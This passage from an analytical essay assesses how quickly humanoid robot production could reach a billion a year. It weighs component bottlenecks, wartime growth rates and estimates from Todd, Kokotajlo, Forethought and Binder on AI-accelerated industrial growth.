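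| Part | Humanoids a year from current output | Increase needed for a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 2,000-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 2,000-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1,000-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 800-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 800-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 670-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 220-fold |

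Reducers are the tightest limit. In Denain and Rivière's design, each humanoid has six planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, often in the elbows. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. The design has only simple hands. With hands as complex as Optimus's, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers, although robots in warehouses and light manufacturing could often do without such hands.

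The supply of reducers can grow because they need tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and manufacturers can make them without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Making a billion a year would require a further increase of roughly 70- to 200-fold. The most promising way to reach Todd's figure is probably for firms that make car gearboxes to switch to reducers. They already cut gears in enormous numbers, though to looser tolerances. None of these sources tests how many firms could switch, and Tesla's trouble with custom gears suggests that switching would be hard.

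Batteries look like a smaller problem. Denain and Rivière put world battery production at 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 2 kilowatt-hours for each of a billion robots. The Optimus prototype that Tesla showed in 2022 had a 2.3 kilowatt-hour pack, so a billion robots like it would need slightly more than the world's output. If the robot drew the 0.3 kilowatts that Todd assumes, the pack would last between seven and eight hours.

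In his LessWrong comments, Todd mentioned a suggestion that a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. That looks far too high on these figures, unless each robot had several spare battery packs. Electric cars use most of today's batteries, and one car's pack holds enough for twenty or more robots, so car makers that switched to robots would free up a large supply. But robots working around the clock would wear out their packs faster. Each robot would use about three full charges a day, or more than 3,000 in three years, and might well need a second pack.

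### From three years to five

Taking factories and parts together, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making humanoids at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the new factories open on schedule. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need simple hands.

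Production would have to grow 10- to 14-fold each year to get from 5 or 10 million robots a year to a billion in the two years that remain of Todd's five. At the wartime rates of 2.8- to 4.65-fold a year, it would take another three to five years, so production would reach a billion robots a year six to eight years after the shock, provided the supply of reducers kept pace. That is still faster than the 10 to 20 years that Lee expects from a good prototype, though, judging by Fremont, some of the work of making a robot durable continues after the production line is in place.

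## How much faster AI and robot labour could make the build-out

Those growth rates all come from industries that people ran. Todd expects a world with capable robots to have other kinds of advanced AI too, which could manage factory construction while the first robots worked on building sites day and night. He guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task, could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than has been possible in the past.

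### Guesses about superintelligence

Todd doesn't specify which historical pace he has in mind. If he means yearly doubling, his multiplier shortens the build-out from 17 years to between 1.7 and 8.5, with annual production doubling every five weeks at the fast end and every six months at the slow end. If he means the wartime pace of American fighter production, the build-out shortens from 11 years to between 1.1 and 5.5. No model supports the multiplier, and the range includes scale-ups much faster and much slower than his five years.

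Kokotajlo made a bolder guess in his comment on Todd's LessWrong post, which was that production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. He imagined an AI that studied the records of companies such as Tesla and Boston Dynamics and took a week to plan a refit of existing factories. Six months later the factories would be making a million robots a year, up a hundredfold from 10,000. At the same growth rate, production would pass a billion a year after 15 months in total. He thought the bottlenecks couldn't be too severe, because Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, and a superintelligence should outdo Musk by at least as much.

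Tesla's Fremont line, which has the same target of a million robots a year, is a partial test of Kokotajlo's six-month estimate. The refit took less than six months without superintelligence, but full output is at least another year away. An AI might finish the robot's design much sooner, but suppliers would still have to install the machines that cut the gears. Six months therefore looks realistic for the refit but optimistic for reaching full output.

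Todd replied that a further fivefold speed-up from superintelligence sounded plausible. That would shorten his own estimate from five years to one, and the estimate based on wartime growth rates from 6–8 years to 14–19 months.

The scenario *AI 2027* has a similar pace, but Kokotajlo led that project, so it is not independent support. Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, explains the reasoning in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Superintelligent AIs would ask for money, government support and factories, and would get all three. OpenAI was worth more in 2025 than all the American car companies except Tesla combined, so it could have bought Ford. The argument is that if officials in the 1940s could convert industry in three years, superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander refers readers to Todd's essay for most of this and for the number of robots that would result. He is sceptical of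 the one-year pace, though he admits he has only "vague heuristics" against it. Todd's essay doesn't resolve that doubt, because its only support for going faster than history is his own guess.

### Forethought's estimate of the first doubling

In May 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought tried to estimate the pace from economic data, in what they call a rough research note. They use the term "industrial explosion" for the accelerating physical growth that occurs once automated factories can build more automated factories, and they divide it into three stages.

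AI begins by directing human workers, much as Shulman suggested. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and that better-run firms would triple output again. Moving office workers into manual jobs might double it once more, for roughly a tenfold increase in physical output. Robots then replace the human workers, and the factories can reproduce themselves without people. Eventually nanotechnology takes over, with tiny machines that multiply faster because they are quicker to build.

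The tenfold gain from directing human workers is a one-off rise in output, whereas the similar figure at the top of Todd's range is a growth rate. The tenfold gain also looks high, because the workers would have the same machines and power supply as before. A commenter on Forethought's LessWrong post relayed David Manheim's concern that the gain could be much larger, because the best workers might be many times better than average. Todd replied that the studies he had seen usually found output to be normally distributed.

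Davidson and Hadshar cite Todd's essay twice, once on how existing factories might switch to robots and once to support the claim that even after someone develops a perfect humanoid, producing millions would take years, whereas a company could run millions of copies of a new AI almost at once. Their own estimates are of how long the robot stock would take to double for the first time, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines.

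Davidson and Hadshar base one estimate of how quickly factories and machines could double on the value manufacturers add each year. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The paper prints both figures as billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that value went into new factories and machines, it would match the existing capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar note that complex factories can take more than a year to build and that about half the cost of new capital is human labour, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. They also allow for AI managers to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and settle on a year or less. The estimate uses figures for manufacturing alone, but new factories also need mines and power stations.

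The other estimate is a version of Shulman's payback argument:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive earns $240,000.
2. At a cost of $100,000, the robot pays for itself in five months.
3. That cost includes only a small share of the factory. As Shulman had noted, doubling within a year raises capital costs about tenfold, and building the new factories in weeks would cost more still.
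4. Both problems become manageable at a doubling time of about two years, so the estimate rises to between one and two years.
5. AI would replace the human planning and design work in the robot's cost, perhaps half the total, which brings the doubling time back to about a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the other. Like Shulman's version, it relies on today's wages. Their estimate for the first doubling is "on the order of a year" in the main text, but "a few years" at the end of the appendix with the calculations, just after a list of reasons to expect the shorter end. Comparable products (solar panels, smartphones and electric cars) have all doubled about every two years, which falls between the two estimates.

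They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. They estimate from learning curves in other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

### Binder's input-output tables

Binder's series on the industrial explosion uses much more detailed data. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into input-output tables. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that smelters use, and the entry for aircraft includes the aluminium that aircraft makers use. Other tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

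In Binder's account, extra factories are of little use today because there would be nobody to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. If robots and AI did the work, industry could produce everything it needs, including its workers. Growth would then depend on how fast the stock of machines, buildings and power plants could produce a copy of itself.

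*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026) calculates this speed from an equation that amounts to

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each of 398 industries. Ax is what they use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. Binder sets consumption to zero and finds the mix of industries that gives the highest g. Suppose there were only one industry, and each dollar of output used up 50 cents of inputs and wore out 5 cents of capital, leaving 45 cents to invest. If the industry needed 75 cents of capital per dollar of yearly output, it could grow at a rate of 0.6 a year and double in about 14 months.

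The real tables give similar results. The rows below are cumulative and assume that plants run around the clock except for necessary downtime.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
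| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Binder's figures suggest that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would slow growth significantly, lengthening the second row's doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5, although he writes that it would not. This case matters because its robots cost $300,000 each, and the most capable humanoids already cost several hundred thousand dollars. However, the calculation uses American production methods from 2017. Binder expects considerably faster growth once firms redesign production for machines, with a doubling time of perhaps four to eight months.

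### From today's economy to a self-copying one

These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Machinery is 1% of American output now and would be 17% at the maximum growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026) models the transition for the United States, with a planner who directs investment towards growth while keeping everyone's consumption at today's level. Electricity is the slowest of the crucial industries to expand. With realistic construction delays, its output doubles in about four years and again in roughly two more.

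In the same model, the American robot stock passes 20 million around year 4 and reaches hundreds of millions by year 8, without allowing for construction delays. Binder checks this against Denain and Rivière's 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030, but their figure is annual production and his is a stock. Converting his stock to annual production allows a better comparison with Todd. Yearly doubling from 20 million in year 4 gives 320 million in year 8, about half of them built that year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if other countries built robots at the same rate relative to their output, the world would make over 600 million in year 8 and more than a billion the year after. Production would therefore pass a billion a year about nine years after full automation, compared with five in Todd's estimate.

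Binder also finds that reusing existing capital helps very little. Even if the planner can demolish or repurpose any of the country's $50 trillion of fixed assets without losing any value, electricity output doubles at most a few months sooner. Most existing capital is already used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is no use for building factories.

This doesn't directly refute an argument that depends on converting car factories, though it appears to weaken it. Binder asks how fast a whole economy can grow. That economy needs few robots, and making them accounts for only 1.4% of its output, so extra robot factories would hardly speed up its growth. Todd asks how many robots the world could make if employers wanted billions of them. He also lets car production fall, while Binder keeps consumption constant. Converting car plants could therefore greatly increase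 the supply of robots while barely affecting Binder's result.

But Binder's work points to power as a problem for Todd's numbers. If each robot used 0.3 kilowatts, as Todd assumes, an eventual stock of three billion would use about a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. At Binder's figure of 1 kilowatt, they would use most of it.

Chips may be a bigger problem, and one LessWrong commenter expected chip production to be the main limit on doubling physical capital. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that chip makers could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. He said he hadn't investigated this in detail and that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables.

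His reply is weaker for Todd's scenario, which has far more robots. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, so an eight-chip server could run about 30 robots working nonstop. Including its share of a data centre, the server costs $425,000, or about $14,000 per robot, seven times Todd's price for the body. A billion robots a year would need about 270 million of these chips a year, many times what the industry makes now. The brain estimate could be a hundred times too high or too low, so chips might add little to the cost of a robot or might make a billion robots a year impossible.

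### Why converted factories have to come first

The doubling times in these estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, with superintelligence | Annual robot production | 3 weeks |
| Todd's five years | Annual robot production | 3.6 months |
| US fighter planes in the Second World War | Annual production | 8 months |
| Forethought | Robot stock | About a year at first |
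| Binder | A fully automated economy | About a year |

At a steady growth rate, annual production and the stock double in the same time, so the first four rows are comparable. If robots doubled their number every year, the build-out would take 17 years, the delay Todd hoped car factories would avoid. Even if they doubled every four months, the fastest rate in Binder's range, it would take five and a half years.

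With Forethought's acceleration, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. In theory, production would then reach a billion robots a year in just under six years. But the last doublings would take 11 days each, far less time than it takes to build a factory. Physical growth that fast would require a different technology, not just more of today's robots.

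So robots that build robots can't account for Todd's five-year figure, and the early growth has to come from existing factories. Davidson and Hadshar likewise write that industry can grow at first by shifting more of its existing capital to robots, and that it needs new factories only once there are more robots than that capital can produce. If converting factories raised production to between 10 and 30 million robots a year in three years, as Denain and Rivière think a wartime-style effort might, five to seven yearly doublings would then bring it to a billion, for a total of eight to ten years.

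A LessWrong commenter told Todd that robots building robot factories should be the dominant factor in growth. Todd doubted that they would have a huge effect initially, because there are already plenty of human workers. He expected them to matter later, when factories could no longer hire enough people. Denain and Rivière's ratios imply that 4 to 12 million people could staff the factories for a billion robots a year, which supports his view. Any early speed-up would have to come mainly from AI that designs better robots, plans the refits and helps suppliers expand.

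### Todd's later argument and its critics

By 2026 Todd was giving robot labour a much larger role. In his article on feedback loops for 80,000 Hours, he argues that without robots, extra AI eventually stops being useful, because people already have more advice than they can act on. Robotics then becomes the most profitable activity in the world. Owners spend their robots' earnings on more robots, and the larger workforce earns more. Today an economy can add factories much more easily than workers, so output grows slowly. If it could double both, output would roughly double too, an assumption economists call constant returns to scale.

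Todd supports this with a result from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's review of the arguments for explosive growth. He reports that adding a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 to a standard growth model makes total output grow by 30% a year, which would double it about every 2.6 years. If the machines also did research, growth would keep accelerating. The 30% figure is weak evidence about the first five years of robot production, because robots could multiply many times over while still a small part of the economy.

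Todd acknowledges that robots may be unable, or not allowed, to do enough tasks for the explosion to start. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. That is more than four doublings, which would leave several years to automate the rest. This argument works well if most people can quickly learn the remaining task. But if the task is setting up precision machine tools or repairing robots, there could be a shortage of trained people long before production had grown 20-fold.

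Forethought's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026) presents Binder's annual doubling as holding even under heavy regulation. Binder's tables include what American firms spent complying with the rules in force in 2017, but not the cost of new rules written for a robot boom. He accepts that regulation will slow deployment, but argues that slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Those years matter a great deal for Todd's estimate, because he starts counting when capable robots exist, so a five-year delay would double it.

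Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said "very little about its likelihood". This criticism is fair, because Binder's model assumes a planner who coordinates every industry. When people's consumption is allowed to rise, the modelled economy also invests 40 to 50% of its output in the early years, compared with about 18% for American private investment now. However, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* includes a case in which people consume 80% of output, and electricity production still doubles in under six years, before accounting for construction delays. Low saving would therefore slow the explosion but not prevent it. The larger uncertainty is whether machines will ever do all the work, and Binder concedes that economists who expect slow growth may be right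 to doubt it.
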